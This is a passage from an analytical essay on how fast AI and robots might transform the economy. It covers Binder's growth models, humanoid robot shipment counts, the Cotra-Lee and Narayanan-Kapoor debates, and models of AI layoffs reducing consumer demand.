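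If each machine needed a human operator and the country had only 100 operators, additional machines would stand idle, so nobody would build them. The workshops would make 20 replacements a year and spend the rest of their time on consumer goods. Binder argues that real economies are in this position. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment, because there are too few people to operate much more of it.

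Robots remove the limit, but building them takes workshop time and electricity. If each machine needs a robot operator, and building the robot takes a tenth of the time and electricity that building the machine takes, the workshops produce about 109 machines with robots instead of 120 without. After replacements, the country gains 89 machines, and the number of machines doubles in about 13 months instead of 12. The robots slow growth only slightly because most of the workshop time and electricity still goes into the machines they operate.

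Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, does the same for 398 American industries. Its central equation is x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth rate such an economy can sustain. Dividing 0.69 by that rate gives the doubling time.

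The table below converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Plants keep current hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Fuel and mining need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Building and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
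| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The claim that output doubles "roughly every year" therefore applies to an economy that reinvests almost everything. If people consume a realistic share of output, the doubling time in Binder's own figures is closer to two or three years. This is still far faster than today's growth, which doubles output every few decades. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest heavily, because any that did not would quickly fall behind their rivals.

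Binder's robot costs $30,000 and does $30 of work an hour, day and night, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. He writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change growth significantly. But in his technical tables, that rise lengthens the economy's doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years if plants run around the clock. The economy would still grow very fast, but cheap robots and efficient AI matter more than Binder suggests in the essay.

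Binder also shows that growth could be faster than this. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes how production could be redesigned if robot labour were cheap. Factories would no longer need offices or canteens, and owners would choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year. With these changes, output would double every four to eight months.

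All of these results depend on full automation. The person who posted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder says that current AI is not close to doing everything people can do, and that nobody knows whether systems that can will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

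### The robots that exist today

Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counterpoint's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* reports that shipments in the first half were nearly 300 per cent higher than a year earlier.

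Other counts differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that, for the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 humanoid robots and Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. Figures for 2025 range from about 13,000, in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), to 16,000, in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

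Very few of these robots help to make other machines. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 per cent went into entertainment, research and collecting training data, while 13 per cent went into manufacturing and 5 per cent into warehouses and logistics. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve or guide visitors in places like parks and shops, and factory and warehouse projects were still trials, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). One manufacturer, AgiBot, expects to have about 1,000 robots in a single chain of Chinese theme parks by the end of the year.

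Counterpoint's 16,000 robots for 2025 and the 38,000 since then add up to a fleet of about 54,000 at the end of September 2026, if none has broken down. Lee says robots would be everywhere at a scale of 100 million to a billion. Reaching 100 million from 54,000 takes nearly 11 doublings.

| Fleet doubles every | Years to 100 million | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5.4 | 2032 |
| One year | 10.9 | 2037 |
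| Two years | 21.7 | 2048 |

The growth rate affects these dates far more than the disagreement over today's count, because a fleet twice as large would need only one fewer doubling. On Counterpoint's figures, the fleet has recently doubled about every five months, but that is easy from a small base. According to GDN Online, Smart Analytics expects annual shipments to rise from about 60,000 in 2026 to half a million by 2030, which means doubling about every 16 months. For the fleet to reach 100 million by January 2036, when Cotra's ten years end, it would have to double about every ten months. If 10 million robots were enough, it would have to double about every 15 months.

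These doublings are also in sales from human-run factories, so they do not measure the robot doubling time that Davidson and Hadshar estimate. Sales could level off once theme parks have all the robots they want. They could also speed up suddenly if robots became good enough for factory work, because existing manufacturers could switch to making them. Binder points out that a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robot numbers pass 20 million about four years after full automation and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Binder compares this with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5 to 15 million humanoids a year would be plausible by 2030 if demand surged. That is at least ten times the Smart Analytics forecast.

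Cotra and Lee agree that manufacturers can increase production fairly predictably once they have a good design, but disagree on whether today's humanoid robots are good enough for that growth to have begun.

### Permits, materials, energy and the starting point

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the case that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold and examines nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry is keen on technology and lightly regulated. That description fits software companies and chip designers, but self-sufficient AI would also need mines, power stations and transmission lines, which need permits almost everywhere.

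Whether Binder's result holds even under heavy regulation, as Forethought says, depends on what the regulation does. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, raising the average time that building materials sit unused from three months to two years lengthens the doubling time from about 1.0 to 1.4 years. Slow construction alone would therefore not prevent rapid growth. But Binder's doubling times of four to eight months come from a version of the model that has no regulatory delays.

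A limit on the number of permits would slow growth more than a delay in granting them. If an agency takes three years over each application, companies can apply three years ahead. If it approves only 20 power stations a year, companies can build only 20 a year, however many robots they have, and exponential growth stops.

Binder replies that if a state or country refused the robots, the work would move elsewhere, and that some government would always accept them. This is a good reason to doubt that regulation could hold back every country for decades, but a weaker reason to expect no delay in the next ten years, because the first country to accept them may lack chip factories. Davidson and MacAskill say authoritarian governments might have an advantage at this stage.

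Most metals look like a minor obstacle. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of American output, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect on the economy. Copper is the most difficult common metal to supply. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5 per cent copper. In an economy ten times the size, they would be digging ore that is about 0.15 per cent copper and would need more than three times the equipment for each tonne of copper. Manufacturers could often use aluminium instead, which is far more plentiful. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that gold and silver would be harder to supply, estimating that extracting today's quantities from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

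Chips are a more serious gap in this scenario. Another reader argued that advanced chip production, with its long lead times, might be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, but he acknowledged that he had not studied the problem in detail and that his data might obscure it by including chips in a larger industry. His model also treats the United States as a closed economy, so the American electronics industry of 2017 stands in for Taiwan's specialised factories. Losing an industry that is a tiny part of total output can still stop everything if nobody can replace it, so AI could have plenty of steel and electricity but no new processors.

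Energy slows growth in the model more than metal does. Making enough equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. With plants running day and night, a switch to nuclear power lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years, and solar power with four hours of battery storage lengthens it to 1.5 years. A reader objected that four hours is not nearly enough for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and noted that batteries can be expensive, so the doubling time with solar power is probably longer.

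The economy's starting mix of machines causes a longer delay than any of these. The American economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, and has few factories that make machinery. Suppose that only 15 of the invented country's 100 machines are in workshops, while 10 are in power stations and 75 make food and clothing, which people still need. The workshops build 30 machines in the first year, but 20 of those are replacements, so the country gains only 10. If it divides the new machines between workshops and power stations, it gains 20 in the second year, 40 in the third and 80 in the fourth. The total goes from 100 to 110, 130, 170 and 250. The first doubling takes more than three years, and the next takes only about a year and a half.

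The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds the same pattern in the American data. Binder uses energy production as a guide to the size of the economy. Energy production takes 4.3 years to double if people reinvest half of output and new plants take half a year to come into service, and another 2.3 years to double again. If people reinvest 30 per cent and new plants take a year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. These doubling times make it hard to see how AI-directed workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, as *The Industrial Explosion* suggests, unless each product took far less energy to make.

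Binder measures the wait from the day machines can do all human work. He assumes automated industry works well from then on, although early projects would probably go wrong while builders learned. But companies might already have automated a good deal by that day, which would shorten the wait.

### How long a collapse would have

On Cotra's forecast, a collapse would probably have to come before 2036 to stop AI. Court backlogs and falling tax revenue could take that long just to weaken a government, let alone cut off its electricity. A war or a sudden financial crisis could do that damage faster. Cotra's "more likely than not" also leaves a substantial chance that AI will still need people after 2036, and slower kinds of decline would then have time to stop it.

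The length of this period depends less on how fast robots multiply than on when machines can do all human work. If they could do so by 2032 and the build-out took four years, the period would end in 2036. If they could not do so until 2045, it would end in about 2049. A robot doubling time of six months instead of a year would make only a small difference.

Fast growth would not by itself end machines' dependence on people. Binder argues that an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20 could grow twentyfold before running short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could help with the last one. But if those workers stopped coming to work, the much larger machine economy would stop too, so an industrial explosion could be well under way before AI was self-sufficient.

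The first years of a build-out would put their own strain on society. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods at first. Factories might hire more people for a while, which would help some of those who had lost office jobs. People who could not do that work would lose their wages just as a new cooker or a roof repair became more expensive. AI would also rely most heavily on manual labour at this stage. A general strike by electricians and builders could halt the expansion in its first year, but would have much less effect once robots could do the same work.

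## The case that both changes come slowly

The fastest growth estimates start from the day machines can do all human work, and Timothy B. Lee thinks that day is probably decades away. In a June 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median forecast for its arrival is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10 to 20 per cent.

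Lee bases this more on his reporting than on any model. He has covered driverless cars and delivery robots, and in his experience such machines always take longer to spread than people expect, because companies have to raise money, build factories and get permits. If he is right, a collapse could still stop AI in the 2060s.

### The last few per cent of a job

Lee expects companies to automate mainly with specialised machines. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can do 90 per cent of a task if somebody puts a box of parts next to it. A humanoid robot could fetch the box itself, but it would cost more and break down more often, so the company buys the arm and keeps the person. Similarly, a lorry might drive itself to a depot where somebody unloads it. Lee thinks such machines will take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, and that companies will then expand production with machines and people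 working together.

People could therefore remain necessary even if most of them lost their jobs. Suppose a warehouse employs 100 people, machines take over 99 per cent of the work, and the warehouse then handles three times as many goods. It would now need three people. The other 97 would lose their jobs, but the warehouse still couldn't run without those three.

The company would also have little reason to replace the last three workers. Their wages would be a tiny part of its costs, and plenty of unemployed people would take the work. That would change if production grew so much that workers became scarce, as they eventually do in Binder's account of an economy where people still do one task in 20.

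Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will learn the remaining tasks. She expects AI to be much better at handling surprises within ten years. A robot that met an unfamiliar fault could read the textbooks, do the repair badly at first, and improve by trial and error. This would work well where mistakes do little harm. A robot can drop a box of parts several times while it learns, but a bad first attempt on a high-voltage line could black out a town.

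Driverless cars show how long it can take software to learn to handle the last few per cent of situations. According to Lee, software from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago. Getting to 99.99 per cent meant making a hundred times fewer mistakes, and nobody could predict how long that would take.

### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

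About six years ago, Lee went to George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why. He suspects that they needed more engineering to make them reliable and easy to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that the profit on each delivery was small.

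Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 3,000 robots at about 300 locations in eight countries. The company's published yearly totals imply about 1.3 million deliveries in 2024 and 2.5 million in 2025, nearly double but still only two or three a day for each robot. The company claims that a robot delivery costs $3 to $4 less than one by a human rider. If so, thin profits are less of an obstacle than Lee suspects, although the company does not break out repair costs.

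Waymo has grown faster. Lautier, in *Robotaxis : Waymo grossit à toute allure, mais l'Europe doit encore patienter*, reports that about 4,000 of its taxis now carry passengers in 15 American cities. Paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in September 2024 to 500,000 two years later, doubling about every seven months. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities at the start of September. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week in late October, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

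The growth has been expensive. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found in data from the California regulator that Waymo's cars completed more than 1.5 million rides in the state in September but drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo's new Chinese-built minivan costs about $75,000 less to make than the Jaguar it replaces, but Lautier notes that a 102.5 per cent American tariff cancels much of the saving.

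Both sides can use this history. Cotra thinks software held back driverless cars and now holds back humanoid robots. The world already had plenty of cars when Waymo began, and the long wait was for software that could drive them. But once the software worked, Waymo still had to buy vehicles and open one city at a time, as Lee would expect. The record also shows that a technology can grow slowly for many years and then grow tenfold in two. If humanoid robots are still clumsy in 2030, that will not prove they will be in 2035.

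### Hands, touch and repairs

Lee doubts that better software would be enough for humanoid robots, because their bodies are also worse than ours. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. He says a robot can dance because dancing is mostly physics, but it struggles to pick something up without crushing it.

Rodney Brooks makes this case in detail in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has both long experience and a commercial interest in the question. Engineers have built robot hands with jointed fingers for decades, but he says none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Most factory robots still use two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s.

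Brooks describes an experiment from the laboratory of Roland Johansson at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled with the matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see them and feel the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

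Companies such as Tesla and Figure plan to train their robots on videos of people working with their hands. Brooks argues that these videos leave out touch, which matters most. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to record them and which parts of the signal to keep. Nobody has done this for touch. He describes a promising experiment at MIT in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand with touch sensors, so that the system records touch along with movement. But he expects even slightly dexterous humanoid robots to take more than ten years to make a profit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Brooks considers the billions now going into humanoids a waste of money.

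Readers of the essay reasonably objected that language models learned to write without seeing or touching the things they write about, so robots might learn to use their hands from data that seems just as inadequate. They also noted that robots could use sensors that people lack, such as infrared, much as driverless cars use lasers. Brooks replied that he did not object to other sensors and was arguing only that ordinary video would not be enough. His argument therefore counts against the training methods popular in 2025 more than against robot hands in general.

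Lee himself suggests that if robots were cheap and reliable but had poor hands, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs so that the robots could do most tasks. That would be a huge job in an old power station, but much easier in a new factory. An automated industry that built most of its own plants could therefore manage with less dexterous robots than one that took over existing ones.

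Brooks also warns that full-size walking robots are dangerous. They stay upright by pumping energy into their legs, and when they fall, those legs can hit a bystander very hard. He advises people to stay at least three metres away. This makes the robots harder to use beside human workers, who would have to do the last few per cent of the job. In a factory without people, a falling robot could damage only itself and the equipment.

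Lee thinks energy use, reliability and repair costs matter at least as much as hands. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days, and contrasts it with a human body that can work for 10 to 30 years. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of any particular robot. If 1,000 robots worked day and night, and each broke down every 100 hours and took five hours to repair, keeping them running would take about 200 full-time technicians. If they ran for 5,000 hours between breakdowns, it would take about four.

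If the robots could repair one another, even the unreliable fleet would spend only about a twentieth of its time on repairs, although it would also need a steady supply of parts. So for AI that has to survive without people, whether robots can do the repairs matters more than how often they break down. But repairs such as replacing a worn motor inside an elbow need dexterous hands.

Price may be less of a problem. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), argues that machines that lift real loads cannot keep shrinking as computer chips did, and that their price might fall by a factor of four at most. Even a fourfold cut would bring the $100,000 robot in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate down to $25,000, which is below the price Binder assumes.

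The chance Lee gives to "never" comes from a more basic doubt about whether machines can match living things. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Steel and plastic also don't heal themselves the way a cut finger does. The partly biological machines that Cotra imagines might avoid this problem. Lee accepts that sufficiently capable AI would probably find some solution, but he thinks it could take decades.

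### Why organisations adopt AI slowly

Lee's argument is mainly about machines. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people and organisations will also slow AI down. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from diffusion, the spread of products into everyday use. In his programming example, language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. Some people then start to make simple apps with it, and software highly tailored to each user might follow much later.

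Electrification shows why the last part can be slow. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factories gained much from it only after their owners rearranged them around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Each industry had to experiment to learn what worked.

Organisations have more reasons to delay adopting AI where mistakes can kill. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One signal it used was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the infection. Doctors who rely on a bad tool also risk a malpractice suit. Narayanan and Kapoor,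 in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, cite this liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices as reasons why careless use will not become widespread.

AI also has to learn on the job, and the real world limits how fast it can do that. A chess program can play millions of games against itself in a few hours, but a driverless car has to practise on roads, where safety concerns limit how quickly a company can expand its tests. A new drug needs trials on patients. Much of the knowledge in an organisation exists only in its employees' habits, so AI may have to learn it separately in each company.

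*AI as Normal Technology* also quotes the sociologist Karen Levy on lorry drivers, who inspect their vehicles, secure loads, keep food cold, make repairs and deal with paperwork. Levy expects these tasks to be much harder to automate than motorway driving, which supports Lee's prediction about the last few per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI and telling it what to do.

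The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The reply argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot today without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also argues that AI could learn from far fewer examples than it does now, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

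Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access to a tool is not the same as diffusion. They cite a survey in which about 12 per cent of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. They add that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. These figures are about two years old, a long time in this field, and the two surveys of doctors asked different questions.

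The AI Futures Project focuses mainly on three groups of users: AI companies, governments and armed forces. It expects AI companies to use their systems to build much better ones, which could then help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI would still face external obstacles, such as laws and the time trials take. But they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

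The two sides disagree less about physical industry. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that robots and factory conversions face more barriers than software does, although it expects AI to help overcome them. The case for slow diffusion is therefore stronger for mines and power stations, which self-sufficient AI would depend on, than for office software.

### What slow change would mean for the scenario

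If AI spreads over decades, people have time to retrain and governments have time to change taxes and benefits. A translator who loses work in her fifties might retire, and her daughter might choose another profession. Unemployment is then less likely to rise faster than institutions can cope with.

But slow change also gives a collapse more time to happen while AI still depends on people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing a crisis severe enough to cut off its own supplies. The total chance is about 5 per cent over ten years and about 22 per cent over 50. If slower change reduced the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the total over 50 years would be about 5 per cent again. Slow change makes the scenario less likely only if it reduces the yearly risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the period of dependence.

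Different groups may also adopt AI at different speeds, which makes slow diffusion less reassuring. People already use chatbots to write court complaints, but courts may need new rules, a budget and a procurement process before they can use AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century. If public institutions adapt that slowly while citizens and companies move faster, the result looks much like the overload that Hammond fears.

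### Fast change in offices, slow change everywhere else

The collapse scenario is most plausible if AI takes over office work quickly while robots improve slowly. In a country with 100 workers, 40 of them in offices, 30 people would lose their jobs if AI took over three-quarters of the office work in five years. Both the country and the AI would still depend on electricians, miners and lorry loaders.

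The last few per cent of the work, which AI cannot do, is also easier for people to cover in an office. If an AI accountant cannot handle one tax return in 100, a specialist anywhere in the country can finish it over the internet and do the same for many other firms. But someone has to be at the mine to fix a jammed conveyor belt. A company can therefore cut its office staff much further than its repair crews.

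Lee does not rule this case out. He has said he would not be surprised if AI had the mental abilities needed for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he expects the physical abilities to take much longer. His slow forecast is about machines that can maintain themselves, so it is only weak evidence about how soon office workers might lose their jobs.

The AI Futures Project's view also includes a period like this, though probably a short one.

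Narayanan and Kapoor are the most sceptical. They call the sudden automation of a large part of the economy implausible, and the barriers they describe apply to law firms as well as factories. They also warn that mixing their view with that of *AI 2027* can produce an inconsistent picture. But a mixed case, in which office work is automated quickly and robotics advances slowly, can be consistent, because a firm can run new software on computers it already owns, while robots need factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect different industries at different speeds, and they note that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs. They also say that no one knows what the social effects will be over the next three to five years. Their account makes the mixed case unlikely but not impossible.

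If it happened, two of the five claims in the collapse scenario would be true together. AI would be displacing people faster than society could adjust, and it would not yet be self-sufficient. The power supply would still not be in immediate danger, because the crews who maintain it would keep their jobs. Office layoffs could affect their work only indirectly, for example if unpaid bills bankrupted the electricity company or political conflict stopped repairs. If AI scheduled the crews and ordered their parts, a power cut at a data centre could also delay the repair of the line that supplies it.

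### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee make very different forecasts but would watch much the same things over the next two or three years. Cotra wants graphs of how robot hands are improving and how quickly manufacturers are producing humanoid robots. She would also like to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows. Otherwise, researchers would still have to discover how to build one.

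Lee would look at how many humanoid robots there are and what they can do, but especially at what they cost and how easily people can repair them. A rapid rise in their numbers would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Shipments have already begun to rise rapidly, though few of the robots do factory work. Lee would expect full automation within a decade or so only if companies were putting humanoids into a growing share of ordinary jobs.

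Cotra and Lee disagree about specialised machines. Cotra would count any automation that reduces the number of people the AI supply chain needs, whatever the machines look like. Lee treats humanoids as the crucial sign, because he thinks specialised machines could spread very widely and still leave the last 1 per cent of the work to people. Brooks expects companies to keep using the word "humanoid" for robots with wheels, three arms or suction cups, which may make that sign harder to interpret.

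A chip factory that doubled its output without hiring anyone would be good evidence for Cotra's forecast. Lee would still want to see what happened when a machine broke down and nobody was there to fix it.

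## Could automation shrink the whole economy?

Office layoffs could threaten the power supply indirectly, by weakening the rest of the economy. An accountant who loses her job stops eating out, and the restaurant lets a waiter go. Economists usually expect such losses to fade, because automation lowers costs and people spend what they save on something else. In several recent models, however, the losses may persist under certain conditions.

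In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms would keep cutting jobs if they could all see that they were losing their customers. Their answer is a demand externality. Each firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales, and the firm making the cuts ignores that loss. The paper first appeared in March 2026 and was still a preprint in November, when a revised version with more cautious claims appeared.

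### Why each firm cuts too many jobs

In the model, identical firms sell the same product. Every job produces the same amount whether a person or an AI system does it, but AI is cheaper. Workers spend part of their wages on the product, and owners spend nothing on it. People who lose their jobs recover some of their income through new work or benefits.

In an invented example, ten such firms each employ 100 workers who earn $50,000 a year. An AI system can do one person's job for $20,000, which saves the firm $30,000. A worker who loses her job recovers a fifth of her pay, so she is $40,000 poorer. She would have spent 90 per cent of that money on these firms' products, so their combined sales fall by $36,000.

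The ten firms share the lost sales equally. The firm that laid her off loses $3,600 in sales and saves $30,000, so it gains $26,400. The other nine firms lose $32,400 between them. The layoff leaves the ten firms $6,000 worse off in total, even though it made money for the firm that ordered it.

The table shows how one firm's yearly profit changes if each firm either keeps all its workers or replaces them all.

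| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine replace their workers |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its workers | $0 | −$3.24 million |
| This firm replaces its workers | +$2.64 million | −$0.60 million |

Whatever the other firms do, this firm ends up $2.64 million better off by replacing its workers than by keeping them. All ten firms therefore replace their workers, and each ends up $600,000 worse off than if none had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better forecasts would not prevent it, because each manager already knows what will happen.

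In practice, some jobs are harder to automate than others, so firms may automate only some of them. Let s be the saving per job, ℓ the sales that all the firms together lose from one layoff, N the number of firms, and k a measure of how quickly automation gets harder. Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, as long as this lies between zero and one. The firms' combined profit would be highest at a share of (s − ℓ)/k. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is the excess automation. A monopoly has no excess because it bears the whole loss of sales. The excess grows with the number of competitors because each bears a smaller part of the loss.

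One of the paper's illustrations has seven firms. AI costs 30 per cent of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the product, people who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their pay, and k equals one worker's wage. The formulas then give 65 per cent automation, whereas 35 per cent would maximise the firms' combined profits. Workers' total income falls by about 45 per cent instead of 25 per cent. Owners still gain, but much less than they could have. Their profits rise by about 1.6 per cent of the original wage bill, compared with about 6.1 per cent if the firms had automated only 35 per cent.

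### Why a tax works and a basic income does not

As a remedy, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that other firms lose. In the example with ten firms, the tax would be $32,400. Replacing the worker would save the firm $30,000 in wages, but it would pay the tax and lose $3,600 of its own sales. The firm would keep her because replacing her would cost it $6,000 overall.

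A universal basic income raises every firm's sales, but it doesn't change this calculation. The worker receives the same payment whether or not she has a job, so laying her off still gains the firm $26,400. Taxing profits doesn't remove the incentive either. If the government took half, the firm would still gain $13,200 from the layoff.

Benefits that go only to people who have lost their jobs work better. If the worker recovered half her pay instead of a fifth, the ten firms would lose $22,500 in sales when one of them laid her off, but their combined profit would rise by $7,500. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that such benefits reduce the excess, as does retraining that leads to well-paid work. In the November revision, they say only that transfers and falling wages "need not eliminate" it.

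The firms could also agree to keep their workers. In the example, even eight firms acting together would choose to automate, because they would bear only $28,800 of the lost sales from each layoff. Nine firms would bear $32,400, so they would keep their workers. But any one of them could gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and the others would find it hard to check how much of its work AI was doing.

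A tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records, which makes the tax easier to enforce than a private agreement. It would still have to decide how many jobs a piece of software had replaced, which would be difficult if a firm simply hired fewer people. A country that acted alone might also drive the automated work abroad. The paper suggests international coordination or a charge on imports, like those some governments use in climate policy.

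### Where the money goes

Output does not fall in the model, so it is a weaker basis for predicting a slump than the paper's title suggests. Each job produces one unit whether or not a person does it, so the ten firms make exactly as much after replacing everyone. The price falls until all the goods sell, which reduces the firms' revenue but gives their customers the same goods for less money. The paper's target is maximum combined profit, which is also what a cartel would aim for, and it leaves out this benefit to customers. The model would produce a slump only with some addition, such as firms that go bankrupt or prices that stay too high for the goods to sell.

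The model also leaves out any spending by AI suppliers. When AI replaces a worker on $50,000, the firm's owner keeps $30,000 and the AI supplier receives $20,000. One extension of the model allows owners to spend some of their savings on the product, but in the example with ten firms, even spending all $30,000 would not make up for $36,000 of lost sales. A real supplier would also spend much of its $20,000 on electricity, equipment and wages, and the people who received that money would buy things too.

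The owners and suppliers who received the money might not buy anything from these ten firms, so the industry could still shrink. However, spending across the whole economy would fall only if they held on to the money or sent it abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a bigger problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. Layoffs do have that effect, but the owners' and suppliers' spending would reach the other industries too, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

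### Debt, savings and the supply of machines

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) presents a stress test of what might happen under severe conditions, not a forecast. In this scenario, firms automate more when falling sales shrink their profits. AI also creates new work for people, such as checking what it produces. If new work appears fast enough, labour's share of national income holds steady. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on how fast AI improves. When AI improves slowly, the share falls to a new stable level. Above a certain rate of improvement, the decline reinforces itself until the share reaches zero.

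That last outcome is hard to accept on Chen's own assumptions. In the middle of his range, AI could do 60 per cent of all tasks and firms would eventually automate 80 per cent of those, which leaves people doing about half of all tasks. Labour's share could approach zero only if people did that work for almost nothing. The short proof in the main text does not support the claim either. As printed, its condition for stability is easier to meet when displacement is stronger, but Chen claims the opposite. He leaves the full derivation to an appendix, so this may be only a slip in the summary.

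Chen's figures on household spending are more useful. The best-paid fifth of Americans account for 47 to 65 per cent of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI might take over. If their incomes and spending both fell by 10 per cent, total consumer spending would fall by 4.7 to 6.5 per cent. Chen compares that to the drop during the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

Many of these people also have large mortgages. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is one and a half times her debt payments has about a 2 per cent chance of defaulting in a given year. The chance rises to 18 per cent if she permanently loses a fifth of her income, and to 40 per cent if she loses three-tenths. Widespread defaults would require many borrowers to lose income at once and lenders to be unable to renegotiate. Chen points out that house prices in Detroit fell by 40 per cent when its car industry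 declined in the 2000s, but such local distress need not become a national crisis.

The paper's wage data are weak evidence that any of this has begun. Wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but this was also true, to a lesser degree, between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT. The difference between the two periods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

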